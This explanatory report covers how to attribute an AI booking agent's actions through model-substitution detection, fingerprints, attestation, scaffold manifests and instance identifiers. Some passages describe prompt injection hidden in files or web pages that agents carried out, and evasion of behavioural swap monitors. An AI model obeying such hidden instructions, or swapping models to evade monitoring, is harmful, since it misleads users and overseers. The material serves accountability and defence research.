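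A later, more detailed study of resellers, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), found 17 "shadow APIs" in the code of 187 research papers. These are unofficial services that claim to offer models such as GPT-5. The researchers tested eight models at three of the services with LLMmap, a tool that sends chosen questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the advertised model unusually poorly. At two services, "GPT-5" looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through the shadow APIs.

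A failed test may not mean that the provider substituted another model. One endpoint advertised GPT-5-mini but matched the larger GPT-5. A provider would be unlikely to save money by substituting a larger model, so the tool may have confused two close relatives. To measure the error rates, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also built six endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the advertised model 3% of the time and accepted a substitute 5% of the time. For Model Equality Testing, the figures were 4.7% and 18.7%.

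Lin and colleagues found similar variation at ten commercial gateways. They trained classifiers on answers to 55 questions in mathematics, science, recent events and geography. The classifiers attributed 97% of the official API's GPT-5 answers to GPT-5, but only 13% of the answers that the worst gateway labelled GPT-5. Several other gateways scored above 90%, so buying through a reseller doesn't by itself make the model name unreliable.

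### Partial routing and honest differences

A provider that replaces only some responses is harder to catch. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) introduces IRIS, a test that asks for random numbers and strings and looks for patterns typical of each model. When a substitute handled 30% of requests, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. This average covers only pairs of models that were easy enough to tell apart during calibration. If IRIS already had samples from the substitute, it could also estimate the substitute's share of requests to within about four percentage points.

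However, IRIS also flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers that were serving the same model, because of differences in quantisation and low-level code. This is useful to a customer who paid for full precision, but a court that wants to know whether the model was Llama or Qwen could easily misread the result.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tried to separate substitution from honest differences in settings. Their method needs the weights of the advertised model. It runs each prompt and response through that model and measures the surprisal of every token, which is high when the model considered the token unlikely. The score for a response is

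z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(total variance).

A provider's settings tend to shift the scores of all the responses together, while a substitute model produces individual responses that stand out. The method therefore finds the temperature setting (which controls how randomly the model picks tokens) that best centres the scores on zero, then counts the responses with z above 3. It flags the endpoint if the count is higher than the advertised model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

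Mei and colleagues tested this on 26 apparently honest endpoints for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. With 200 requests per audit, no endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. They then simulated providers that sent 10% of requests to a substitute model. The method detected at least 69% of these substitutions in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. Model Equality Testing detected none in the short-response tests that compared the two methods. An audit cost at most 16 cents in API charges and took at most eight minutes on one graphics processor.

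The method did poorly on one substitute, Qwen3.8-27B's predecessor running on the developer's own platform. When that model wrote longer responses, the method detected it at most 7% of the time. A provider could plausibly substitute an older release, and the difference could matter a great deal if the developer had fixed the fare-code error in the new one.

When an endpoint added its own system prompt, the method also flagged it in 79% of audits with short responses and 99% of audits with long ones. This is a serious problem for agents, because nearly every scaffold adds a system prompt. An expert would have to reproduce the scaffold's instructions before concluding that the model was not the one claimed.

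Even a correct finding of partial routing may not settle a dispute over one purchase. If a provider sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model at random and there is no other evidence about the traveller's booking, there is a 90% chance that the advertised model handled it. An audit in March also doesn't establish what the provider was running in January. Four of the 17 shadow APIs had closed by the time Zhang, Jiang and colleagues published. An expert might be able to apply the API-TAIL method to old logs, which contain prompts and responses, but Mei and colleagues did not try this.

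### Fingerprints

Most of the tests above start from an advertised model, but a fingerprint can also help when nobody knows which model was involved. Bruckner built one from requests for a single word, such as a random number, a colour or the result of a coin flip, in four languages. Models don't answer these requests randomly, and each has its own biases. Asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47.

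Bruckner collected about 326,000 responses from 165 models for $34.44, or about 21 cents per model. The method rejected 7.3% of true identity claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones, at a threshold set to make the two error rates equal. With about 120 requests per audit, both rates rose to 10.6%. These figures come from comparing two halves of the same collection of responses, which is easier than comparing responses from different providers. The method performed noticeably worse when the reference came from a different provider. In 10 of 34 comparisons of the same model at two providers, the difference was more typical of two different models. The study left out models that always reason before answering, so its error rates may not apply to agents that use them.

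Fingerprints are less informative about a model's ancestry. Bruckner's method identified the correct family 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. An Nvidia model derived from Llama looked more like Qwen than Llama, probably because heavy further training had obscured its origins.

Investigators who have a model's weights can examine its internal states. *TokenPrint* (2026), tested on 32 models, reads a fingerprint of the model's lineage from those states at several depths. A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training the model to give a particular response to a secret trigger. In tests for *CTCC* (2025), planted triggers still worked after 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation, whereas a method that only searches for revealing prompts became less effective at 4 bits. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its planted fingerprints survived fine-tuning on two datasets. A planted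 fingerprint can link a modified copy to the original developer even when the hash no longer matches, but it does not reveal who modified or ran a particular copy, because every copy of the release contains it.

### How much a match proves

Suppose an investigator has 200 equally likely candidate models and a test that matches the true model 95% of the time and any other given model 1% of the time. If the test matches model M, the probability that M was responsible is about 32%, not 95%.

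The reason is that there are 199 other candidates. On average, a 1% false-match rate would produce about two false matches among them (199 × 0.01 = 1.99), compared with 0.95 true matches from M. The probability that M acted is therefore

0.95 / (0.95 + 1.99) ≈ 0.32.

Civil courts in the United States generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, so this match alone would not be enough. With 200 candidates, the probability that the match is correct would exceed 50% only if the false-match rate were below about 0.48%.

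Other evidence can change this probability considerably. If the provider's records narrow the candidates to five models, the same match gives a probability of 96%. A second test with the same error rates would raise the original 32% to about 98% if its errors were independent of the first test's. They may not be, because a model closely related to M could falsely match on both tests.

The published error rates are worse than those in the example. The table applies the same calculation to them.

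| Test | True-match rate | False-match rate | Probability with 200 candidates | Probability with 5 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95% | 1% | 32% | 96% |
| LLMmap, as measured by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | 97% | 5% | 9% | 83% |
| One-word fingerprint of Bruckner | 92.7% | 7.3% | 6% | 76% |
| Model Equality Testing, as measured by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues | 95.3% | 18.7% | 2.5% | 56% |

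The LLMmap and Model Equality Testing rows are probably too pessimistic for 200 candidates. Their false-match rates come from only three substitutes, two of them close relatives of the advertised model, and most of the other 199 models would be easier to rule out. Still, an output test is much better at checking a model already named in the records than at identifying one without any prior lead. An expert witness should report the false-match rate and the list of candidates along with the match.

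### Attestation and proofs of inference

Hardware attestation produces evidence while the model is running. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area designed so that even the machine's owner cannot alter what happens inside it. The chip hashes the software it loads there and signs the hash with a key from the manufacturer. If that software checks the hash of the weights and signs each response, the customer has evidence that a particular model produced a particular answer. The customer still has to trust the chip maker, the security of the hardware and the software that does the checking.

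Attestation is most attractive where output tests are weak. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studied substitution by smaller, fine-tuned and unrelated models. According to Zhang, Zhang and Qin, the paper argues for falling back on trusted hardware because a substitute that handles only a few requests is hard to detect.

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produced this output from this prompt, and the customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. Generating the proof takes an amount of computation that is hard to justify for a large model answering millions of routine requests. Mei and colleagues mention three other schemes, SVIP, TOPLOC and DiFR, that verify inference with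 the provider's cooperation and allow for small numerical differences between machines.

All of these methods must be set up before the agent acts. If the booking agency's provider did not produce an attestation or proof when the agent bought the ticket, the traveller cannot obtain one afterwards.

### The ABCD framework

Ramil and colleagues propose to combine several kinds of evidence. They designed their ABCD framework for open markets on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls, where agents may trade without human approval. It has four layers:

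- Algorithmic fingerprint: the model's hash, architecture and version.
- Behavioural fingerprint: how the agent performs over time, such as its response time and how often it refuses requests.
- Cryptographic identity: a key pair for each agent and an identifier derived from the public key.
- Delegation: who owns the agent, what it may do and until when.

The paper proves three theorems under six assumptions. It assumes that nobody can find two files with the same hash or forge a signature, that no two agents share an identifier, and that fewer than a third of the ledger's computers are faulty. It also assumes that identifiers come from the agents' own keys, that anyone checking them reads only finalised entries, and that an action counts as happening when the ledger finalises it.

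One theorem states that an attacker without an agent's private key has only a negligible chance of passing as that agent. This follows fairly directly from the assumption about signatures. The theorem does not cover stolen keys or someone registering many new agents, though the framework charges a fee to discourage mass registration.

Another theorem covers permissions. The agent's digital wallet carries out an action only if the ledger shows the right owner and a current, unrevoked permission. Large trades also have to wait so that a revocation can take effect first. In the paper's example, the wait is 64 blocks (about 13 minutes) and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. An owner who revokes five blocks after the agent submits a trade will stop it, but one who revokes after 50 blocks may be too late.

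The most relevant theorem here, and also the weakest, concerns model swapping, in which someone replaces the registered weights with others. According to the theorem, the framework will detect the swap if at least one monitored measure of behaviour differs from its baseline by more than a set tolerance. For example, suppose an agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 15, and the tolerance is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds. A response time of 280 milliseconds triggers an alert, but 230 does not.

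The theorem thus assumes the hard part, that the swap visibly changes behaviour. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as conditional, not circular. They say that monitoring more measures and setting tighter tolerances would make evasion harder. But tighter tolerances also produce more false alarms, since a congested network can slow an honest agent. In the API-TAIL tests, the older release was almost undetectable, which suggests that some realistic swaps would stay within the tolerances.

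The model hash does not close this gap in the ABCD framework, because nobody can check it against the running weights, which the owner keeps private after deployment. Ramil and colleagues criticise the scheme of Huang and colleagues for treating the hash as a label that depends on an outside issuer's word, but anyone relying on the ABCD hash must likewise trust the owner. An owner who registered one model and ran another from the first day might never trigger an alert, because the baseline would describe the unregistered model. Hardware attestation could address this, but the framework excludes it in order to work on ordinary machines.

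Ramil and colleagues illustrate the framework with a worked example but report no experiment. They give no measured detection or false-alarm rates and do not test how many real model swaps would noticeably change response times or refusals. They also concede that the framework cannot force an owner to pay beyond any money locked up in advance.

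## Identifying the scaffold

Proving which model the booking agent used would not show whether the software around the model asked for confirmation before paying. A model's name is also a poor guide to how well an agent works. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in three scaffolds, and it scored 61.7% in the Latch agent, 48.1% in Claude Code and 38.4% in a basic scaffold.

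### The same model in different scaffolds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 programming tasks in three scaffolds. The simplest kept the whole history in the prompt and passed on raw error messages. The most elaborate summarised old steps, retried failed calls, checked the model's output and could return to a saved state. Moving from the simplest to the most elaborate raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points and the other two by 8.5. Changing the model within one scaffold changed the score by at most 5 points, partly because the researchers chose three models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard.

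The effect may be smaller among the products programmers use. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Still, some combinations of model and scaffold stood out. On a larger set of tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two, apparently because OpenCode did not continue responses that reached the length limit. On the hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. Before blaming a scaffold, an expert therefore needs to test it with the model in question and rerun each combination several times.

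Differences in safety can be larger. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 128 ordinary tasks with a malicious instruction hidden in a file, message or web page. GLM-5.2 carried out the attacker's aim in 54.7% of runs in the OpenClaw scaffold, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. It completed more than 92% of the users' tasks in all three, so the OpenClaw version's weakness would not have been obvious from its ordinary work.

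*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) tested agents in a simulated bank with rules on refunds, transfers and cancelling loans, which is closer to the traveller's problem. Four open models each handled 156 cases in five scaffolds. Qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% correctly when a second copy of the model reviewed each action, but 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's rules instead of having them in its prompt. One DeepSeek model's score varied by only 1.9 points across the scaffolds. Huyut calls the evidence that the scaffold's effect differs between models suggestive, not conclusive (p = 0.07).

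Some errors appeared in every scaffold, especially with rules that required counting days, such as a 14-day window for cancelling a loan. If the traveller's model misreads the fare code in several scaffolds, the model is the more likely cause, but if the error appears in only one, that scaffold is more likely to be responsible.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) found a much smaller average effect. Across six models and four safety tests, the type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results. But this average hid opposite effects on different models. On a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, a scaffold that split each question into parts for sub-agents lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split a question, so part of the change may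 reflect how the test measured safety. For a court, how the particular model and scaffold behaved together matters more than the average.

### What to record

A description of the scaffold should cover five parts and name the party who configured each.

| Part | What to record | Who may have configured it | How it could affect the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The exact text, including instructions loaded from files | Scaffold developer, deployer or user | A deployer adds "prefer flexible fares" |
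| Tools | Name, version, description and address, plus a hash of the code if available | Scaffold developer, user or outside supplier | An update to the booking tool makes business class the default |
| Memory | The stored text and the settings for searching it | The user and the agent itself | An old note mentions that the traveller likes legroom |
| Permissions | Accounts, spending limits and actions that need approval | Deployer or user | Someone switches off confirmation for purchases |
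| Control code | Version and settings, such as length limits and rules for retrying | Scaffold developer | The software cuts off a long list of fares before the cheapest one |

The record should include the agent's memory, even when it looks harmless. When Huyut added 80 innocuous entries of customer history to the prompt, rule violations rose from 9.6% to 11.1%. The record should also show what the agent retrieved, not only that it had access to the manual. In the scaffold that had to search for the rules, violations occurred in 17.1% of cases where the search missed the relevant section and in 10.3% where it found one.

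Tools are difficult to identify because outsiders often supply them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites an incident in which a tool for the email service Postmark leaked messages by blind-copying them, and recommends checking such tools against a signed inventory. This check works for a tool the deployer has downloaded, but if the tool runs on the supplier's server, the supplier can change its code without changing its name, description or address.

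Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that records similar information, including how the agent retries, what it logs and when a human must approve an action. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes an inventory that also covers the agent's level of autonomy and the scope of its credentials. The Harness Card does not record who chose each setting, which is essential for deciding whom to sue, though not for comparing test scores.

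### A worked manifest

A manifest is a file that lists these parts. To give the manifest an identifier, the software first puts the entries in a fixed order and format, because even an extra space would change the hash. It then hashes the result. The following manifest for the traveller's agent is in alphabetical order. Each two-digit code stands in for the hash of that entry's full contents.

| Entry | Configured by | Code |
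|---|---|---|
| Control code, release 5.2 | Scaffold developer | 41 |
| Memory, as of 09:00 | Traveller and agent | 17 |
| Permissions, spend up to €400 | Traveller | 63 |
| System prompt, version 12 | Deployer | 28 |
| Tool: flight search 1.4 | Scaffold developer | 55 |

Real systems use a hash function such as SHA-256, which is impractical to work out by hand. A toy version can start with the first code and, for each later entry, multiply the running total by 31, add the next code and keep the remainder after dividing by 997:

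- 41 × 31 + 17 = 1,288, which leaves 291
- 291 × 31 + 63 = 9,084, which leaves 111
- 111 × 31 + 28 = 3,469, which leaves 478
- 478 × 31 + 55 = 14,873, which leaves **915**

The manifest's hash is 915, and the deployer signs that number with its private key. Suppose someone then adds a seat-upgrade tool with the code 72. The calculation needs one more step, 915 × 31 + 72 = 28,437, which leaves a remainder of 521. The old signature covers 915, so it no longer matches the manifest.

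The toy hash has only 997 possible values, so a forger could easily find another manifest that also produces 915. Nobody knows a practical way to do this for SHA-256. The overall hash shows only that something changed, but an examiner who also has the individual codes can see that the first five entries are the same and the upgrade tool is new. Each party could also sign its own entries, so that the scaffold developer would not have to vouch for the traveller's spending limit.

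A valid signature, like a model's hash, does not prove that the agent was running what the manifest lists. For agents that need more assurance, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends checking at run time that the loaded code matches a signed manifest, and blocking high-impact actions if the check fails. The check works best for code, which normally stays the same during a task.

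### When memory and prompts change during a task

If the agent saves a note at 09:01, the 09:00 manifest is out of date. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026), a concept paper for the US standards agency NIST, asks the public whether an agent's identity information should be fixed or depend on the task. There are at least three ways to handle changes made after the manifest.

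**Fixed releases.** The developer or deployer signs one manifest per release, as with ordinary software. This takes little work and lets a developer warn everyone who runs a faulty release. However, Liu and Han cite research showing that popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day. A release number also doesn't capture later changes, such as new memories, extra tools and different spending limits.

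**Snapshots at each action.** The software records a hash of the manifest, current prompt and memory every time the agent uses a tool. This is the most precise evidence of what was in place when the agent bought the ticket. 1,000 SHA-256 hashes take up only 32 kilobytes, but nobody can reconstruct a prompt from its hash, so someone also has to keep the text. If the model receives up to 200,000 tokens each time (roughly 800 kilobytes), full copies for 1,000 actions could take about 800 megabytes. Storing only the changes would need far less. Privacy may be a bigger problem than storage, because the copies could contain the traveller's messages and passport details.

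**Thresholds for a material change.** The agent gets a new identifier only when a change is important enough. *Inspect with AgBOM*, a draft from the software security organisation OWASP, calls for an update whenever a tool, model, memory, knowledge source, connected agent or tool server appears, disappears or changes its capabilities. This rule is easy to automate, but its list of triggers does not mention edits to the system prompt, and a new note in an existing memory might not trigger an update.

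A threshold could instead depend on behaviour, so that an agent gets a new identifier if its test results shift by more than, say, five points. Liu and Han's figures suggest that detecting such a shift reliably would take hundreds of tasks. With 445 tasks, they could detect a difference of about five points 80% of the time. With 45 tasks, they would detect even a difference of a dozen points only about half the time. A five-point threshold would also miss the 1.5-point rise in violations that Huyut found after adding memory, and many such changes could add up without any of them crossing it.

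For attribution, combining release numbers with full snapshots is probably best. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes static attributes, such as the code hash and toolset, from dynamic context, such as the agent's current task and the contents of its memory. It would keep the agent's identity stable and record the versions of its parts over time. A deployer could therefore use release numbers for the parts it ships and save a full snapshot before a payment or another action that is hard to undo. Thresholds would be more useful for deciding when to retest the agent than what to record.

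### What existing formats record

Software companies already exchange software bills of materials, which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines as nested inventories of the elements in a piece of software. Two common formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of extending SPDX to AI. The resulting profiles concentrate on models, training data and software dependencies.

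The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for AI systems in May. It includes a hash of the model and a signature from whoever wrote the inventory. A company without access to the weights should write "unknown" for the hash. The list has no element for the system prompt. The group considered adding a separate element for the system's level of autonomy but decided against it, although it expected autonomy to become more relevant with agents.

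CycloneDX is moving closer to what a court would need. According to OWASP CycloneDX, its version 2.0, due in autumn 2026, can describe what an agent may do, which tools it may call and where a human must approve, and can separately record what the agent has done. The agent may write the record of its actions itself, so that record's value as evidence depends on whether an independent assessor checks it.

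An agent card is a public file that agents use to find each other under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for exchanging tasks. Google Cloud's list of its fields includes the agent's name, version, provider, address and skills, but not its model, system prompt or memory. This omission is deliberate, because the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* aims to let agents cooperate without sharing their plans or how their tools work. The provider can sign the card, but AG2's *Card Signing* explains that signing and checking are both optional in AG2's software. A valid signature protects against a false card that redirects the traveller's agent to another server, but it does not show what was running on the real server.

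Programmers have also tried labelling the code that agents help to write. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* asks contributors to add the line "Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION", followed by any tools. Agents may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. A human must add it and take full responsibility for the contribution. In July 2026, the kernel developer Brauner proposed in *coding-assistants* that the label be shortened to "Assisted-by: LLM", which would remove the agent's name and the model version. A version of the proposal on the kernel mailing list carries the sign-off of Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation. A human would still be responsible for each contribution, but an investigator could no longer use the label to find other code from a faulty agent.

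Agent Trace, an open format that the coding-tool company Cursor introduced in 2026, is more detailed. It links ranges of lines in a file to the model, the coding tool and the conversation that produced them.

| Format | What it names | Main gaps for a scaffold | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDX AI profile | Model, dependencies; a companion profile covers data | System prompt, memory, permissions | File hashes, if supplied |
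| G7 minimum elements | Model, data, system components, security controls | System prompt, autonomy | Model hash, if known, and the author's signature |
| OWASP's agent bill of materials (draft) | Model, tools, memory settings, knowledge sources, connected agents | System prompt, permissions | The author's signature, if the author adds one |
| A2A agent card | Provider, agent version, skills, address | Model, system prompt, memory, control code | The provider's signature, if the provider adds one |
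| Linux "Assisted-by" tag | Agent, model and tools, or just "LLM" and tools under the July patch | System prompt, memory, permissions | Nothing in the tag itself |
| Agent Trace | Coding tool, model and conversation for each range of lines | System prompt, permissions | Whether the lines still match, if the record includes their hash |

### Secrecy and commit-and-reveal

Companies have legitimate reasons not to publish a full manifest. A competitor could copy the system prompt, an attacker could search it for weaknesses, and an agent's memory may contain personal information. But if the whole manifest stays secret, customers cannot compare agents and a victim may not learn enough to bring a claim. After a dispute begins, the company also has an incentive to produce a more favourable prompt than the one it used.

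A commit-and-reveal scheme addresses this last problem. Before the agent acts, the deployer hashes the prompt together with a long random number and lodges only the hash with an independent timestamping service, so the prompt stays private. If a court later orders disclosure, the deployer hands over the prompt and the random number, and an expert hashes them again. If the result matches the lodged hash, it shows that the deployer has not altered the prompt since the timestamp.

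The random number prevents guessing. Suppose an outsider knows the whole prompt except for a spending limit, which is a whole number of euros up to 10,000. Without the random number, the outsider could use a computer to hash all 10,000 versions in well under a second and see which one matches.

Some commercial tools already export hashes in place of prompts. *The AI Bill of Materials Report*, documentation from the security company Mend, describes an inventory that contains hashes and metadata but no raw prompt text. This keeps the prompt private, but the hash is weak evidence if a company stores it only in its own files, because the company could replace both the prompt and the hash.

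Even with an independent timestamp, a deployer could cheat by committing to both a cautious prompt and a reckless one, running the reckless one and revealing the other. To prevent this, each snapshot needs exactly one commitment, tied to the action it covers, and something such as hardware attestation has to show that the agent used that text. The deployer also has to keep the random number and an exact copy of the prompt, including the spaces. If it loses either one, the court cannot check the hash and may have to decide whether to hold the loss against the deployer.

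Some parts of a manifest need more secrecy than others. A deployer could publish the tools, release numbers and approval rules, which customers need before they choose an agent, and publish only commitments to the prompt and memory. If it commits to each entry separately, it can later reveal the disputed spending limit without revealing the traveller's saved messages.

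## Identifying the running instance

Thousands of travellers may use the same booking agent, with the same model and scaffold release. To find the instance that bought the business-class ticket, an investigator needs an identifier specific to that instance. Chan and colleagues proposed detailed rules for assigning such identifiers. The engineers who write internet standards already have identifiers for programs in data centres and are debating how to extend them to agents.

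### What counts as one instance

Chan and colleagues define an instance, such as a chat session, by its context window and the user who started it. They use this definition because one chat does not influence another unless the two exchange messages or change something they share, such as a bank account. If a stranger's booking agent went wrong yesterday, the failure may point to a flaw in the software, but it did not affect the traveller's agent.

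An appendix defines an instance more generally as an initial user plus a history of interaction, and applies this definition to branches and merges. The user may be a person, a group or another program. In a branch, two instances share a past, for example because someone copied a conversation and continued it separately. A merge combines two instances into a third. In one example, a program takes in two users' chats, stages a debate between them and sends both users the result. The debate counts as a new instance because both users can continue their original chats.

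This boundary is imperfect. Two instances on the same graphics processor could interfere with each other because of a programming error or an approximation used to speed up arithmetic. An incident in one branch may also reveal a weakness that the other branch shares, and Chan and colleagues leave open how far an investigator should look.

Memory is a larger problem for current agents. Claude Code loads notes from earlier sessions, so a malicious note saved on Monday can affect a new session on Friday, even though the two sessions have separate context windows. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes memory and the available tools in its definition of an instance. It compares an instance to a process in an operating system, which has its own number so that the system can monitor or restrict it without affecting other copies of the program. But the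 2024 assignment rules do not cover two sessions that share only a memory file.

### The identifier, its attributes and who sees them

The proposed identifier has two parts, a system identifier and an instance identifier, separated by a colon. All instances of a system share the first part. A system is a model plus the software that runs it, so ChatGPT with GPT-4 and ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 have different system identifiers. A deployer could also add the instance's start time.

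Chan and colleagues use "ID" for the identifier together with its attributes, which can describe

- behaviour, such as past incidents,
- properties, such as test results,
- context, such as the system prompt and memory,
- relationships, such as which instances this one started.

Attributes can be more or less specific. An incident history, for example, might cover one instance, one user, or every case in which a particular version of GPT-4 caused trouble at a hospital. Chan and colleagues suggest that deployers start by attaching a system card (a published description of the system), a database of the system's incidents, and the IDs of related instances. They leave out the user's name, and would consider adding a user identifier only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's agent works with critical infrastructure.

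The user, the services an agent contacts and other agents would receive the ID when they deal with the instance. Auditors and regulators would get it later, from records or from someone who had received it. These recipients need not all see the same attributes. The user's identity may be suitable only for government authorities. It is harder to decide who should see a system prompt, because it may contain both private details and a jailbreak (text that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) that a service such as an airline would want to know about. A trusted third party could check the agent's history for hidden instructions and add a certificate to the ID, but it would have to see the whole conversation.

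Companies would also have to pass IDs along. If the booking agency built its agent on another company's system, the agency should link to that company's ID, and a bank that carries out an agent's payment should show the agent's ID to the seller. Otherwise, the agent's actions can't be traced past the first company that doesn't forward the ID.

### The assignment rules

| Event | Identifier | Link |
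|---|---|---|
| A user starts a new chat | New instance identifier | None |
| A user reloads a saved instance | The same identifier | None |
| A user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions | A separate identifier for each branch | To the ancestor |
| Software combines several instances | New identifier for the composite | To each part |
| A user fine-tunes the model | New system identifier | To the original system identifier |

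Chan and colleagues tentatively propose that a reloaded instance should keep its identifier, because its earlier conversation and incidents still help explain its behaviour. They would also accept a new identifier linked to the old one. Claude Code already handles session IDs in much the same way.

Under the rule for fine-tuning, a fine-tuned model counts as a new system because further training can change how a model behaves. A changed hash alone does not settle whether the system is new. The link to the original model preserves a record of the new system's origin. A description of the training data might also be useful, but users may expect the deployer to keep that data private.

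### A worked example

Suppose the traveller's main agent starts one sub-agent to search for flights, one to search for hotels and one to check visa rules. One deployer runs them all. The hotel search uses a cheaper model, so its system identifier is TL2 instead of TA5. The traveller dislikes the flight search's first answer, regenerates it and continues with both versions. The traveller also saves the hotel search at night and reloads it in the morning.

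Later, the traveller pastes the flight search's history into a new chat and runs a laptop program that compares the answers from both branches and recommends a ticket.

| Instance | Identifier | Recorded ancestor | What the deployer could not detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | TA5:1001 | None | |
| Flight search, before the branch | TA5:1002 | TA5:1001 | |
| Hotel search, before and after reloading | TL2:1003 | TA5:1001 | |
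| Visa check | TA5:1004 | TA5:1001 | |
| Flight search, first answer | TA5:1005 | TA5:1002 | |
| Flight search, regenerated answer | TA5:1006 | TA5:1002 | |
| New chat with pasted history | TA5:1007 | None | That it continues TA5:1002 |
| Program on the laptop | None | None | That it exists and combines TA5:1005 and TA5:1006 |

The deployer issues seven identifiers and records five links. It stores each link at both ends, so the main agent's ID also lists its three descendants. The first branch could instead have kept the number 1002, because the rule does not specify which branch, if either, inherits the old identifier. The ancestor links provide the same information either way, as Chan and colleagues note about a similar choice.

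If the airline's records show that TA5:1006 placed the order, an investigator can follow the links back to the flight search and then to the traveller's request for a cheap flight. The other branch, TA5:1005, is not part of that history. However, both branches may have access to the same payment card, so the traveller could end up with two tickets.

If TA5:1007 placed the order, there are no further links to follow. The deployer could look for similar text in the same user's chats, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and possibly appropriate only in high-stakes settings. Links would also be harder to maintain if another company ran the visa check, because the first deployer would need that company to share the sub-agent's identifier.

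### Three ways to fake an ID

Before relying on an ID, the airline has to know that the ID arrived unchanged, that its stated author created it, and that it belongs to the agent placing the order. Chan and colleagues name an attack on each of these conditions.

In **tampering**, an attacker alters the ID on its way to the airline, for example by changing the deployer's name. Chan and colleagues rely on TLS, the encryption behind secure web connections, to prevent this. But Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that proxies and gateways often end one secure connection and open another. An attacker who controlled the gateway could change the ID before sending it on. If the deployer also signs the ID, the airline can detect the change even if the ID has passed through several connections.

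In **ID spoofing**, an attacker invents an ID and claims that a reputable deployer issued it. A digital signature prevents this too, as long as a trusted third party confirms which public key belongs to the deployer.

**Instance spoofing** is harder to stop because the attacker uses a real ID. If a thief copies the ID of the traveller's agent and attaches it to another agent, the deployer's signature is still valid. Chan and colleagues suggest binding the ID to each output, as the C2PA standard binds signed statements about origin to photographs and other content. The airline could then check that the signed statement matches the order it received. Another defence is to tie the credential to a private key and require a new signature on every request. The thief might still resend an old signed order, so Kasselman and colleagues recommend that signed messages expire quickly, name their intended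 recipient and carry a unique number.

These defences do not help if hidden text on a web page steers the traveller's own agent towards the expensive fare, because the ID and the signature would both be real. Kasselman and colleagues propose keeping credentials out of the model's reach so that hidden text cannot make it reveal them. This prevents theft, but the model can still direct the scaffold to make a purchase.

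A verified ID may also link to an outdated description. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its original system card. Chan and colleagues worry that a stolen ID could lead to accusations against an innocent user who lacks the expertise to challenge them. They recommend that investigators not treat an ID as conclusive or rely on it alone.

### SPIFFE, WIMSE and agents as workloads

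Large companies already have to identify thousands of short-lived programs, known as workloads, that call one another. A common way to identify them is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which gives each workload a name such as `spiffe://travel.example/agents/flight-search`. The first part, `travel.example`, is the trust domain, within which the name must be unique. The rest is a path that the organisation chooses.

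Before issuing a credential, a SPIFFE system checks details of the program and the platform it runs on. If these details satisfy the organisation's policy, the program gets a short-lived certificate or token tied to a new cryptographic key. This avoids storing a permanent password or API key that someone could steal.

The Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is developing a more general version of SPIFFE's naming scheme. Under *Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2025), every SPIFFE name is a valid WIMSE identifier, but WIMSE identifiers can also begin with something other than "spiffe".

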